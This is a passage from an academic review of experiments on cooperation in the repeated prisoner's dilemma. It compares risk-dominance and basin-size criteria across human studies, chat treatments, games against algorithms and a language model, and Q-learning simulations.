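| C | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 5% |
| D | 3 | −2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 32% |
| E | 1.83 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 40% |
| F | 1.75 | −1.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 50% |

Games A and B differ only in S, so they have the same existence threshold, yet 40% of people cooperated in A and nobody did in B. Comparing A with C is a stricter test because the two criteria predict opposite changes. C has a smaller temptation, so its existence threshold is lower and cooperation should be more common. It also has a much worse sucker's payoff, so its δ_RD is higher and cooperation should be less common. Cooperation was lower in C, at 5%, as the δ_RD criterion predicts.

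Between E and F, however, the existence threshold falls slightly and cooperation rises from 40% to 50%, even though δ_RD also rises. With 20 people in each game, that is a difference of only two people. (The figures for A and D also include participants from another experiment.) Blonski and colleagues concluded that their threshold had strong predictive power, and the large differences in the table support that conclusion.

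Games C and D have the same δ_RD, but the cooperation rate was 5% in C and 32% in D. People in C faced less temptation to defect (T−R) but a larger possible loss from cooperating (P−S), so they seem to have given the loss more weight. This counts against the axiom that T−R and P−S matter equally. The evidence is weak, though, because the same two sets of payoffs produced rates of 30% and 35% at δ = 0.875.

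### Fifteen experiments together

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey pools the raw data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. About two-thirds of the choices come from papers that at least one of them co-wrote, but they found that the main results also hold in other researchers' data. The table shows how often people cooperated in the opening round as they gained experience.

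| | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperative equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperative equilibrium exists | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The third row contains all the games in the first row, plus those where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. Adding these games barely changes the averages, so with experience, people treat a game whose cooperative equilibrium is too risky much like a game without one.

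Cooperation rates vary widely even among games where cooperation is risk-dominant. Two such games in the pooled data both have δ = 0.875, yet 86% of people cooperated in the one with a sizeBAD of 0.05 and 30% in the one with a sizeBAD of 0.35. Among games where cooperation is risk-dominant, a sizeBAD 0.1 lower was associated with about 11 percentage points more cooperation by the fifteenth supergame. Where cooperation was not risk-dominant, sizeBAD had no clear effect by then.

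An alternative measure is the margin δ − δ_RD, the distance between the discount factor and the risk-dominance threshold. Its correlation with sizeBAD is −0.92 in the pooled data, so Dal Bó and Fréchette could not establish which predicts better. The margin predicts better in some comparisons between individual games. With the payoffs from their own experiment, 30% of people cooperated at R = 32 and δ = 0.9, and 53% at R = 40 and δ = 0.75. SizeBAD wrongly predicts slightly more cooperation in the first game (0.22 against 0.27), while the margin correctly predicts more in the second (0.08 against 0.14).

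The survey also explains why early researchers found so little effect from repetition. When Roth and Murnighan raised δ from 0.105 to 0.895 in 1978, first-round cooperation rose from 19% to only 36%, but their participants played just one supergame at each setting. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that the same change would raise cooperation from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth supergame. Beginners do not seem to misjudge how long the games last. When Dal Bó asked participants in an earlier experiment how many rounds they expected, their answers averaged 1.96 and 3.81, and the correct answers were 2 and 4.

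### The strategies people use

Researchers see only people's moves, and different strategies can produce the same moves. Two people who cooperate throughout might both be playing grim trigger or tit-for-tat, or cooperating unconditionally. To estimate which strategies people use, Dal Bó and Fréchette list candidate strategies, assume that each person follows one of them with occasional mistakes, and find the mix that makes the observed moves most probable. In a later experiment they asked people to specify their strategies in advance, and the estimates agreed well with what people chose.

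Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most behaviour in 15 of the 17 sets of results in the survey, and for at least 70% of it in 11 of them. In the six games of the 2011 experiment, the estimated share of people who always defect ranges from 91% at R = 32 and δ = 0.5 to zero at R = 48 and δ = 0.75. These findings make it more reasonable to calculate sizeBAD from only two strategies, especially because tit-for-tat gives the same payoffs as grim trigger in that calculation. Win-stay-lose-shift is never common among people, although Meylahn and Schäfer found that it is the strategy that keeps Q-learners cooperating.

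Breitmoser argues that people play Semi-Grim, choosing at random with odds that depend on the last round, rather than following fixed rules. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five simple rules without randomness exactly reproduce 84% of play in supergames of more than one round, once people have played four supergames. But much of that play is unbroken cooperation or unbroken defection, which Semi-Grim would usually produce too.

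Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed 12 experiments and found three types of player: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Each type plays much the same way in every experiment. The payoffs and δ affect how many people belong to each type, and the share of defectors falls as δ rises. On either view of how people play, a game's parameters mainly influence whether people try to cooperate.

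### Predicting a session before it takes place

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, use this regularity to predict how much people will cooperate in a session without any data on those people's behavior. They added newer experiments to the survey's data and left out one-shot games, giving them 161 sessions and 2,612 participants. Average cooperation over all rounds was 11% where no cooperative equilibrium exists, 19% where one exists but is not risk-dominant, and 54% where it is risk-dominant.

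Their model has two parts. The first gives the probability that a player opens a supergame with cooperation:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(α + β · (δ − δ_RD) + E)]).

E is the player's experience and starts at zero, so at first only the margin δ − δ_RD distinguishes one game from another. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also tried sizeBAD here, and it predicted slightly less well. After each supergame, the player adds λ times the total payoff to E if they opened with cooperation, and subtracts it if they opened with defection. An opening move that earned a lot therefore becomes more likely. Payoffs are scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0.

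The second part covers every later round and is the same for all players and games. Players cooperate 99.5% of the time after mutual cooperation, 1% of the time after mutual defection, and about 36% of the time after any other round. This rule is a version of Breitmoser's Semi-Grim strategy.

The best-fitting values are α = −0.268, β = 1.291 and λ = 0.182. With these values, a new player opens with cooperation 43% of the time in a game with T = 3, S = −2 and δ = 0.8, where the margin is zero. The table shows how that probability changes after a first supergame of five rounds.

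| First supergame | Total payoff | Next chance of opening with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate throughout | 5 | 66% |
| Player cooperates and is exploited, then both defect | −2 | 35% |
| Player exploits a cooperator, then both defect | 3 | 31% |
| Both defect throughout | 0 | 43% |

The same quantities that determine sizeBAD matter here, but the players don't need beliefs about each other. A lower S makes a failed attempt to cooperate more discouraging. Longer supergames raise the payoff from mutual cooperation, while the gain from exploiting someone comes only once. The share of other players who cooperate determines how often each outcome occurs.

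To forecast cooperation in a session, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulate a large population playing supergames of the same lengths as those in the session. They fit the model's six parameters to other sessions only. For comparison, they give the payoffs, δ, the margin, and the number and lengths of the supergames to three standard machine-learning methods: lasso (a regression that discards weak predictors), support vector regression and gradient-boosted trees. The table gives the typical error in predicted cooperation (the root mean squared error), in percentage points.

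| Task | Same guess for every session | Regression on δ − δ_RD | Best machine-learning method | Learning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a new session | 22.7 | 13.7 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Predict an unfamiliar range of games | 29.7 | 16.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Predict second halves from first halves | 26.4 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 14.8 |

The learning model and the best machine-learning method predict new sessions of familiar games about equally well, but the learning model is better at extrapolating. In the second task, the researchers sorted the games into five groups by how favourable they are to cooperation, and predicted each group from the other four. Gradient-boosted trees did badly, with a typical error of 21 points. The learning model did significantly better than every method except support vector regression, where the difference narrowly missed significance. It was also significantly better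 in the third task. Machine learning might do better with more data, since 161 sessions is a small sample for these methods.

Even the simple regression on δ − δ_RD cuts the typical error by 36% to 46%, depending on the task, so a measure of risk known before anyone plays is informative. The learning model helps to explain why. In all but one of the sessions with a negative margin, people who opened with defection earned more on average than those who opened with cooperation, so people learned to defect. When the margin was above 0.15, cooperation tended to increase over the session. In between, the two openings earned about the same and cooperation stayed near 50%. In the model, learning accounts for about 88% of the variation in opening moves in the last supergame, and the direct effect of the margin accounts for the rest.

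Chance strongly affects cooperation in that middle range. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder simulated 1,000 groups of 14 identical learners playing 10,000 supergames at R = 48 and δ = 0.5, where the margin is 0.11. The median cooperation rate was 40%, but the middle 90% of groups ranged from 0% to 79%. With 1,000 learners in each group and every supergame at its expected length, the range shrank to between 44% and 49%. An experiment with three small sessions could therefore misrepresent such a game, and people who behave differently by the end may have started out alike.

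### Noisy actions

The experiments described so far carried out every choice as the player made it. In an experiment that Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber published in 2012, the computer sometimes changed a player's move. *It's Payback Time*, by Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, reports that many participants used strategies from the tit-for-tat family even though these are not equilibria, and that the risk dominance of tit-for-tat did not explain how much people cooperated.

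Noise makes the criterion harder to apply. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat give the same sizeBAD when there is no noise, but they respond differently to mistakes. With noise, researchers therefore have to know which strategy people are considering before they can measure the risk of cooperating.

Bigoni and colleagues propose a strategy they call Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but can be sustained in equilibrium. They reanalysed the 2012 data and found that Payback accounts for most of the behaviour previously credited to tit-for-tat. Risk dominance calculated with Payback also explains the cooperation rates, so the criterion holds for that experiment after all. But they chose the strategy when they already had the data, so it still needs a test on new data. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder say there are too few experiments with noise to tell whether δ − δ_RD matters in them.

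### A known last round

If both players know when the game will end, backward induction leaves permanent defection as the only equilibrium outcome, and existence predicts no cooperation at any length. Basin size can still vary. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, adapted it to a game of H rounds by again comparing grim trigger with always defect:

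sizeBAD = (P−S) / [(P−S) + H(R−P) − (T−P)].

This is the earlier formula with the fixed length H in place of the expected length 1/(1−δ). It ignores that a player could do better than grim trigger by defecting in the last round.

Researchers had often attributed cooperation in longer games to people's difficulty reasoning backwards through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this explanation against basin size, using two sets of payoffs and two game lengths. R was always 51 and P was always 39. They chose T and S so that eight rounds of the harder game had the same sizeBAD as four rounds of the easier one. The last two columns of the table show cooperation in the first round.

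| T | S | Rounds | sizeBAD | Supergames 1–15 | Supergames 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 | 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 29% | 20% |
| 87 | 5 | 8 | 0.41 | 49% | 57% |
| 63 | 22 | 4 | 0.41 | 49% | 45% |
| 63 | 22 | 8 | 0.19 | 80% | 88% |

Cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the two games with equal sizeBAD, although one requires twice as many steps of backward reasoning. Game length mattered mainly because more rounds made mutual cooperation more valuable relative to the risk.

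Backward induction did appear at the end of the games. By the second half of the sessions, only 3% to 4% of people cooperated in the last round. Participants increasingly used strategies of cooperating up to some round and defecting from then on. In the eight-round version of the easier game, among pairs who had started by cooperating, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten supergames they played.

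This unravelling was too slow to reach the first round within a session. When Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model and simulated 1,000 supergames, first-round cooperation soon fell below 10% in three of the four games. In the fourth, which had the smallest sizeBAD, most simulated players still cooperated in the first round at the end, though the rate was slowly declining.

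## Experiments that change what people know about the other player

Basin size predicts how much people cooperate, but that does not prove that doubt about the other player is the reason. Mutual cooperation also tends to pay more in games with a small basin, and Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's learning model reproduces much of the pattern without any such doubt. If doubt matters in itself, cooperation should change when people become more or less sure of the other player, even with the same payoffs.

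### Larger groups

Adding players is one way to increase doubt. Vespa and colleagues, joined by Marta Boczoń for the 2024 version of their paper, extended sizeBAD to groups in which everyone has to cooperate. A cooperator gets R if all the others cooperate and S if any of them defects. A player who cooperates gives up the same amount, X, whatever the others do, so T−R and P−S both equal X.

Suppose again that each player chooses between grim trigger and always defect. Choosing grim trigger costs X in the first round for certain. With probability Q, all the others have chosen it too, and the whole group then cooperates in every later round. Grim trigger is worthwhile when

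Q · [δ/(1−δ)] · (R−P) ≥ X.

In the experiment R was $20, P was $11 and δ was 0.75, so later cooperation was worth $27. If X is $9, Q has to be at least 9/27, or one-third. With two players, Q is just the probability that the other one plays grim trigger, which makes sizeBAD 0.33. In a group of four, three others have to choose grim trigger. If each does so independently with probability p, then Q = p³, and p has to be at least 0.69. For N players,

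sizeBAD = [(1−δ)X / (δ(R−P))]^(1/(N−1)).

This formula assumes that players think the others choose independently. A player who expects all the others to make the same choice would set Q equal to p, so group size would make no difference. Vespa and colleagues used this as a rival hypothesis.

The formula also allows a strict test, because lowering the cost of cooperating can exactly offset enlarging the group. Cutting X to $1 brings sizeBAD for a group of four back to 0.33, and enlarging that group to ten raises it to 0.69 again. Each of 252 University of Pittsburgh students played 20 supergames in one of four treatments, and the table shows how often they cooperated in the last five supergames.

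| Players | X | sizeBAD, independent choices | sizeBAD, identical choices | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 79% | 41% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 4% | 1% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 36% | 19% |

Both treatments with a sizeBAD of 0.69 produced less cooperation than either treatment with 0.33, in the first round and afterwards. The rival identical-choices assumption implies that moving from two to four players at a cost of $9 changes nothing, but first-round cooperation almost disappeared with that change. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two assumptions to the data, the identical-choices assumption received a weight of only 3% to 9%.

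Treatments with equal basins should also produce equal cooperation, but the results are mixed. In the first round, people cooperated about 30 percentage points more when it cost $1 than when it cost $9, at both basin sizes. In later rounds, the prediction held at a basin size of 0.33 but not at 0.69, where the cooperation rate was 19% at $1 and 1% at $9. The 19% reflects failed attempts to cooperate. In the last five supergames, nobody in either of those treatments ever saw all the others cooperate, but participants kept trying more often after a failure when it cost only $1. Basin size was therefore a better predictor of whether groups managed to cooperate than of whether their members tried. Two-player experiments could not have shown this, because first-round and later cooperation move closely together in them.

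Experienced players also responded to group size. In two further treatments with a cost of $9, the researchers changed the group size without warning after ten supergames. When it fell from four to two, first-round cooperation rose immediately from 18% to 60%. When it rose from two to four, cooperation stayed high at first, then declined to 17% by the last supergame. People seem to have needed to see several attempts fail before they gave up.

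In another treatment, a group of four needed only two cooperators. A player's cooperation then matters only if exactly one of the other three cooperates. If none does, the group still falls short. If two or more do, the player could have defected and earned $9 more in each round. At a cost of $9, no belief about the others makes grim trigger the better choice, so sizeBAD is 1. As the theory predicts, these groups reached the required number of cooperators less often than pairs who both had to cooperate (26% of rounds, compared with 36%). But groups of four who all had to cooperate never succeeded, although their sizeBAD was lower, at 0.69.

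### Letting people talk

Experimenters can also reduce players' doubt about what the other player will do. In *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, Ghidoni and Suetens had one player move before the other in each round. This does not change when cooperation is an equilibrium, but the second player no longer has to guess what the first will do. The order of moves affected cooperation when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate.

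Conversation reduces players' doubt about each other. Vespa and colleagues took their least cooperative treatment, with four players and a cost of $9, and let each group exchange free-form messages before each of the last ten supergames. First-round cooperation reached 99% and later cooperation 81%, compared with 4% and 1% without chat. SizeBAD is 0.69 with or without chat, so it no longer predicted behavior once players could talk.

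They then tried chat with δ lowered to 0.5. If everyone cooperates, each player can expect $20/(1−0.5) = $40 in total. A player who defects immediately can expect $29 + $11, which is also $40. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, but any doubt that all three others will cooperate makes defecting the better choice. Only 30% of participants cooperated in the first round with chat, and 4% in later rounds.

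Both results make sense if we read sizeBAD as how confident a player needs to be that the others will cooperate. Chat doesn't affect this threshold, but it does change how confident players are. Andres assumes that people who can talk are 90% confident in each other player, which makes the chance that three others all cooperate 0.9³, or 0.73. That is well above the one-third needed at δ = 0.75, but below the certainty needed at δ = 0.5.

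Andres also measured people's confidence directly in an experiment with 132 students in Potsdam. They played five supergames with T = 100, R = 90, P = 80 and δ = 0.75. S was either 70 or 0, and some students could chat for a minute before each supergame. The existence threshold is 0.50 in all four treatments. The threshold in the table allows for doubt by assuming a confidence of 0.9 with chat and 0.5 without. With a confidence of 0.5, it is the same as the risk-dominance threshold.

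| Treatment | Threshold | Average belief that the other would cooperate, supergame 1 | Same, supergame 5 | Cooperated in first round, all supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, S = 70 | 0.53 | 82% | 82% | 97% |
| Chat, S = 0 | 0.65 | 85% | 69% | 78% |
| No chat, S = 70 | 0.67 | 55% | 41% | 51% |
| No chat, S = 0 | 0.90 | 35% | 16% | 22% |

Cooperation falls as this threshold rises, whereas the existence threshold would predict no difference. The sucker's payoff still affected cooperation when people could talk, so talking did not remove all their doubt. In the later supergames, students who had discussed risk and trust were less confident and cooperated less than those who had simply agreed to cooperate.

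The thresholds predict the order of the treatments better than the size of the differences. The second and third rows have almost the same threshold, but their cooperation rates differ by 27 points. Beliefs do not fully explain the choices either. With S = 0, sizeBAD is 0.80. The average belief with chat had dropped to 69% by the last supergame, yet 70% of students still cooperated. Some students may have been confident and others doubtful, which the average would hide. Students also stated their beliefs just after choosing and were not paid for accuracy, so some may have given an answer that justified their choice.

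Chat could increase cooperation without reducing players' doubt about each other. In the first version of their paper, Vespa and colleagues concluded from the chat results that strategic uncertainty is the causal channel. In the 2024 version, they are more cautious and note that messages might only reduce the social distance between players and make it easier to trust. Chat failed at δ = 0.5, so friendliness alone was not enough to sustain cooperation, but it may still have played a part at δ = 0.75.

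### Cooperation without the risk

If doubt about the other player were the only obstacle to cooperation, people should almost always cooperate once it is gone. *Cooperation to the Fullest Extent Possible?* describes an experiment with a modified prisoner's dilemma in which players do not have to trade off cooperation against strategic risk. Cooperation stayed below 50% in both repeated treatments. The author attributes this partly to the complexity of repeated games and partly to slightly more strategic uncertainty than the usual models assume, which would mean the modified game did not remove all the doubt.

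Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed uncertainty about the other player's strategy more thoroughly by having people play against a program and telling them that it used grim trigger. The payoffs were T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, which put the existence threshold for δ at 0.5. To maximise expected points, a person should therefore cooperate in every round when δ is above 0.5 and never when it is below.

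An earlier version, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022), describes the main experiment in detail. In it, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 supergames at six values of δ between 0.1 and 0.7. The screen displayed the program's next move before participants chose theirs. First-round cooperation among the students rose from 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Using Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, the researchers estimated that the same change in δ would raise cooperation between humans from 16% to 63%, even after 25 supergames. Knowing the other player's strategy thus seems to have made the students more responsive to δ. Cooperation among the online workers rose less, from 26% to 74%. A robot opponent also removes any concern for the other player's earnings, so the comparison with human opponents does not isolate the effect of doubt about what the other player will do.

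Certainty about the other player did not lead people to play well. At δ = 0.7, cooperating throughout is worth 250 points and defecting from the start 190, yet about a quarter of participants defected in the first round. In a later treatment with longer games, at δ = 0.85, 22% defected in the first round, although cooperating throughout is worth 500 points and defecting from the start 290. Depending on the group, only 1% to 3% of people made the best choice in every round of every supergame.

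Some of the mistakes are hard to explain by any theory of risk. Between 40% and 54% of participants cooperated at least once after they had defected, by which point the program was certain to defect for the rest of the supergame. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made fewer of these errors and earned more.

Other participants cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently guessing that the supergame was about to end. Since the chance of ending is the same after every round, a player with good reason to cooperate in the first round has the same reason in the tenth. But this behaviour became more common with experience. Among the students, it rose from 10% of supergames in the first half of the session to 14% in the second. In an experiment between people, a researcher could easily mistake it for a loss of trust in the other player.

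### Learning algorithms as opponents

People who played against the grim-trigger program knew its fixed strategy. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) told their 1,847 online participants what kind of opponent they faced, but not how it would play. One group played against other people. A second group played against an algorithm that copied the first group's choices. A third played against a learning algorithm that the researchers had trained to earn as much as possible against the copying algorithm.

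With T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, the existence threshold is 0.375 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.583. The experiment used three values of δ, all above the existence threshold but only one above the risk-dominance threshold. The table shows how often people cooperated in the first round of each supergame, excluding their first three supergames.

| δ | sizeBAD | Against a human | Against the copying algorithm | Against the profit-maximising algorithm |
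|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 0.14 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The risk-dominance threshold predicted people's behaviour best when they played against the profit-maximising algorithm. Cooperation was 48 points higher above the threshold than below it, compared with 37 points against the copying algorithm and 29 against humans. The profit-maximising algorithm always opened with cooperation at δ = 0.85 and never did at the two lower values. Blonski and colleagues describe this as complete agreement with the risk-dominance threshold. This pattern is evidence against the existence threshold, but with only three values of δ, any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 would fit equally well.

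The algorithm's behaviour also explains much of the improvement in predicting people. At the two lower values of δ, participants faced an opponent that never started by cooperating, and by the tenth supergame hardly any of them cooperated either. They were no longer uncertain about this particular opponent because they had learned how it played.

The copying algorithm is a better test of whether people treat machines differently, because it played as the human participants had. People cooperated with it 11 to 23 points less than with other humans. They may have expected less cooperation from it or cared less about its earnings, but their choices alone do not show which.

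At δ = 0.85, the profit-maximising algorithm was a safer partner than a human because it always cooperated in the first round, yet fewer people cooperated with it. The researchers attribute this to its being a machine. However, people earned an average of 87 points against the algorithm while it earned 56, so they were often exploiting it successfully. Some of them may have defected because of how it played rather than because it was a machine.

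### A chatbot that almost always opens with cooperation

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) combined a machine opponent with conversation. The 234 participants played seven supergames with T = 37, R = 30, P = 17, S = 0 and δ = 0.8, which gives a sizeBAD of 0.27. Most played against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI that kept no memory of earlier supergames. The table shows how often the human participants cooperated across all rounds.

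| Partner | Conversation | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | before each supergame | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | before every round | 85% |
| Human | before every round | 76% |

Without conversation, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98% of supergames, and when cooperation broke down, the human was almost always the first to defect. Yet 40% of people always defected, according to the strategy estimates. They could expect to earn fewer points this way, because GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, and against tit-for-tat a player can expect 150 points from cooperating throughout and 105 from always defecting. People did learn to some extent, as both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three supergames and 52% in the last three.

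A single conversation before each supergame almost eliminated consistent defection, although GPT-5.2's own opening moves hardly changed. The sessions without conversation took place at a different university, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 35 points. Talking again before every round added almost nothing, whereas it added about 11 points in Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment between humans, which used the same payoffs but noisy actions. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use the extra conversations to repair cooperation after a defection, and so have little need for them when their partner rarely defects first.

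They also found no sign of the reluctance to cooperate with machines that Blonski and colleagues reported. When people could talk before every round, they cooperated slightly more with GPT-5.2 than with another human, and the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three supergames. The experiment had no treatment in which two humans played without talking, so it cannot show whether the reluctance exists in that setting.

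Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected GPT-5.2 to do. The people who always defected may have doubted that it would cooperate, as the theory assumes, or they may have expected it to cooperate and taken advantage. One-shot games give the second explanation some support. Karpus and colleagues found in 2021 that people expected machines to be as cooperative as humans, but cooperated with them less and felt less guilty about exploiting them. If that also happens in repeated games, conversation may work partly by making people less willing to exploit their partner, which a calculation based only on a player's own payoffs and beliefs does not include.

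## Q-learners in the games people played

Besides weighing risk, people in a repeated game may feel guilty about exploiting a partner or trust someone they have talked to. Q-learners have no such feelings and hold no beliefs about the other player, so they allow a cleaner test of whether the payoffs and δ alone predict cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues ran this test by having Q-learners play the same games as people.

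### Twelve games, 1,000 pairs in each

They combined the three rewards from Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment (32, 40 and 48) with four discount factors (0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95), keeping T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. They simulated each of the twelve games 1,000 times, pairing two new learners for the whole of each run. The baseline settings, described earlier, follow Calvano and colleagues' work on pricing. Every entry in the learners' tables started at 6/(1−δ) plus a random number between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.75 that is about 24, far below the 100 that permanent mutual defection is worth.

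The human figures for eight of the games come from earlier laboratory experiments. Nobody had tested people at R = 40 or 48 with δ = 0.9 or 0.95, so Kasberger and colleagues ran those four games with 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam. Each person played up to 15 supergames, with partners drawn at random from a group of ten.

The table lists the games from the largest sizeBAD to the smallest. The human figures cover all rounds of all supergames, so they differ from the opening-round figures given earlier for some of the same games.

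| R | δ | Cooperation is | sizeBAD | Q-learners cooperated | People cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | not an equilibrium | 1 | 0% | 8% |
| 32 | 0.75 | an equilibrium only | 0.81 | 0% | 19% |
| 40 | 0.5 | an equilibrium only | 0.72 | 0% | 21% |
| 48 | 0.5 | also risk-dominant | 0.38 | 3% | 45% |
| 40 | 0.75 | also risk-dominant | 0.27 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 32 | 0.9 | also risk-dominant | 0.22 | 9% | 36% |
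| 48 | 0.75 | also risk-dominant | 0.16 | 31% | 68% |
| 32 | 0.95 | also risk-dominant | 0.10 | 38% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.9 | also risk-dominant | 0.09 | 39% | 80% |
| 48 | 0.9 | also risk-dominant | 0.06 | 66% | 89% |
| 40 | 0.95 | also risk-dominant | 0.05 | 55% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.95 | also risk-dominant | 0.03 | 60% | 88% |

A cooperative equilibrium exists in eleven of the twelve games, but in four of those eleven the learners cooperated less than 3% of the time. The existence threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether Q-learners cooperate, as it is for people. Only one game has no cooperative equilibrium, so these results are weak evidence on whether learners need one to cooperate. Kasberger and colleagues note that Q-learners with no memory can end up cooperating, even though defection is then the only equilibrium.

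Risk dominance predicts cooperation better. The learners never cooperated in the three games where cooperation is not risk-dominant, and they cooperated 33% of the time on average in the other nine. People averaged 8% in the game with no cooperative equilibrium, 20% in the two where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and 67% in the nine where it is risk-dominant. But risk dominance was not enough to make the learners cooperate in all nine games, as they almost always defected in two of them, R = 48 with δ = 0.5 and R = 40 with δ = 0.75.

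The gap between people and learners is largest in the second of these games. People cooperated 60% of the time and the learners 0.35%, roughly the rate that four cooperating pairs in 1,000 would produce. Kasberger and colleagues tried five other ways of filling in the learners' starting tables, some much more optimistic, and cooperation in this game never exceeded 0.5%, so the starting tables do not explain the low rate.

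People cooperated more than the learners in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. One of the four differences that were not significant was 41 percentage points, at R = 40 and δ = 0.9. Only six groups of people played that game, and the learners' results varied widely, with most pairs cooperating nearly always or nearly never. The learners' average of 39% therefore mainly reflects how many pairs learned to cooperate, rather than how often each pair cooperated.

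The two sets of figures also measure different stages of learning. The learners' rates were measured after training, while the human rates include rounds in which people were still learning how others play. In the four new games, people cooperated in 68% to 73% of rounds in their first supergame and 86% to 99% in their last, so the gap between experienced people and trained learners is wider in those games than the table shows. In the least favourable games it is probably narrower, since Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people there cooperate less as they gain experience.

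### Which criterion ranks the games best

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. Kasberger and colleagues do not report rank correlations, so the ones below are new calculations from their published averages. Each compares the ranking of the twelve games by cooperation with their ranking by one of three measures, counting a smaller sizeBAD as more favourable.

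| Measure | Q-learners | People |
|---|---|---|
| sizeBAD | 0.965 | 0.930 |
| δ − δ_RD | 0.887 | 0.965 |
| δ − δ_SPE | 0.873 | 0.951 |

SizeBAD does best for the learners, while all three measures, including the distance from the existence threshold, do about equally well for people. With only twelve games, small differences in this table mean little. SizeBAD and δ − δ_RD disagree about which game is more favourable in eight of the 66 pairs of games. Among the learners, sizeBAD is right in six of those pairs and δ − δ_RD in one, and in the remaining pair neither game produced any cooperation. Among people, δ − δ_RD is right in five and sizeBAD in three.

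The game with R = 32 and δ = 0.95 is much more favourable to cooperation than the game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75 by sizeBAD (0.10 against 0.27), but very slightly less favourable by δ − δ_RD (0.134 against 0.145). The learners cooperated 38% of the time in the first game and almost never in the second, while people cooperated 52% of the time in the first and 60% in the second. Compared with people, the learners seem to respond more to a long future and less to a high reward.

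The ranking also doesn't show the shape of the relationship. Cooperation among the learners stays close to zero until sizeBAD falls to about 0.2 and then rises steeply, so a straight line fits it badly. Ordinary correlations, which measure how well a straight line fits, reverse the order of the three measures. In absolute value, they are 0.86 for δ − δ_RD, 0.80 for δ − δ_SPE and 0.77 for sizeBAD. SizeBAD is the best of the three for predicting which of two games will produce more cooperation among these learners, but it is a poor choice for a simple linear regression.

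### Why these games cannot isolate risk

S is 12 in all twelve games, and this limits what the high correlation for sizeBAD can show. With P−S fixed at 13 and T−P at 25, the formula for sizeBAD reduces to

sizeBAD = 13 / [(R−P)/(1−δ) − 12].

The only part that changes from game to game is (R−P)/(1−δ), the total amount by which permanent mutual cooperation beats permanent mutual defection. A cooperative equilibrium exists when this amount is at least T−P, which is 25 points. Ranking the games by their margin over this threshold, without considering risk, would therefore give exactly the same order as sizeBAD.

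The existence measure in the table does worse only because it expresses the margin as a difference in δ. In the twelve games, learners cooperate more when mutual cooperation is worth more in the long run. An experimenter has to vary S to find out whether the danger of cooperating alone also matters.

### How small the basin has to be

People cooperated more than half the time in every game with a sizeBAD of 0.27 or less, except at R = 32 and δ = 0.9, where they cooperated 36% of the time, and less than half the time in every game with a sizeBAD of 0.38 or more. The Q-learners passed 50% only in the three games with a sizeBAD of 0.06 or less, and at 0.09 they cooperated 39% of the time. To cooperate more than half the time, the learners therefore need a sizeBAD about a quarter as large as people do.

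Part of that gap comes from how the learners cooperate. The table shows which strategies they had learned by the end of training in the seven games where they cooperated more than 3% of the time. It includes one that hardly anyone had described before, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift. A player who follows it cooperates only if both players defected in the last round.

| R | δ | Always defect | Win-shift-lose-shift | Win-stay-lose-shift | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | Grim trigger |
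|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.9 | 68% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 47% | 38% | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 34% | 2% | 10% | 17% | 9% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.9 | 43% | 7% | 18% | 7% | 6% | 0% |
| 48 | 0.9 | 3% | 56% | 15% | 8% | 11% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 23% | 9% | 18% | 19% | 13% | 0% |
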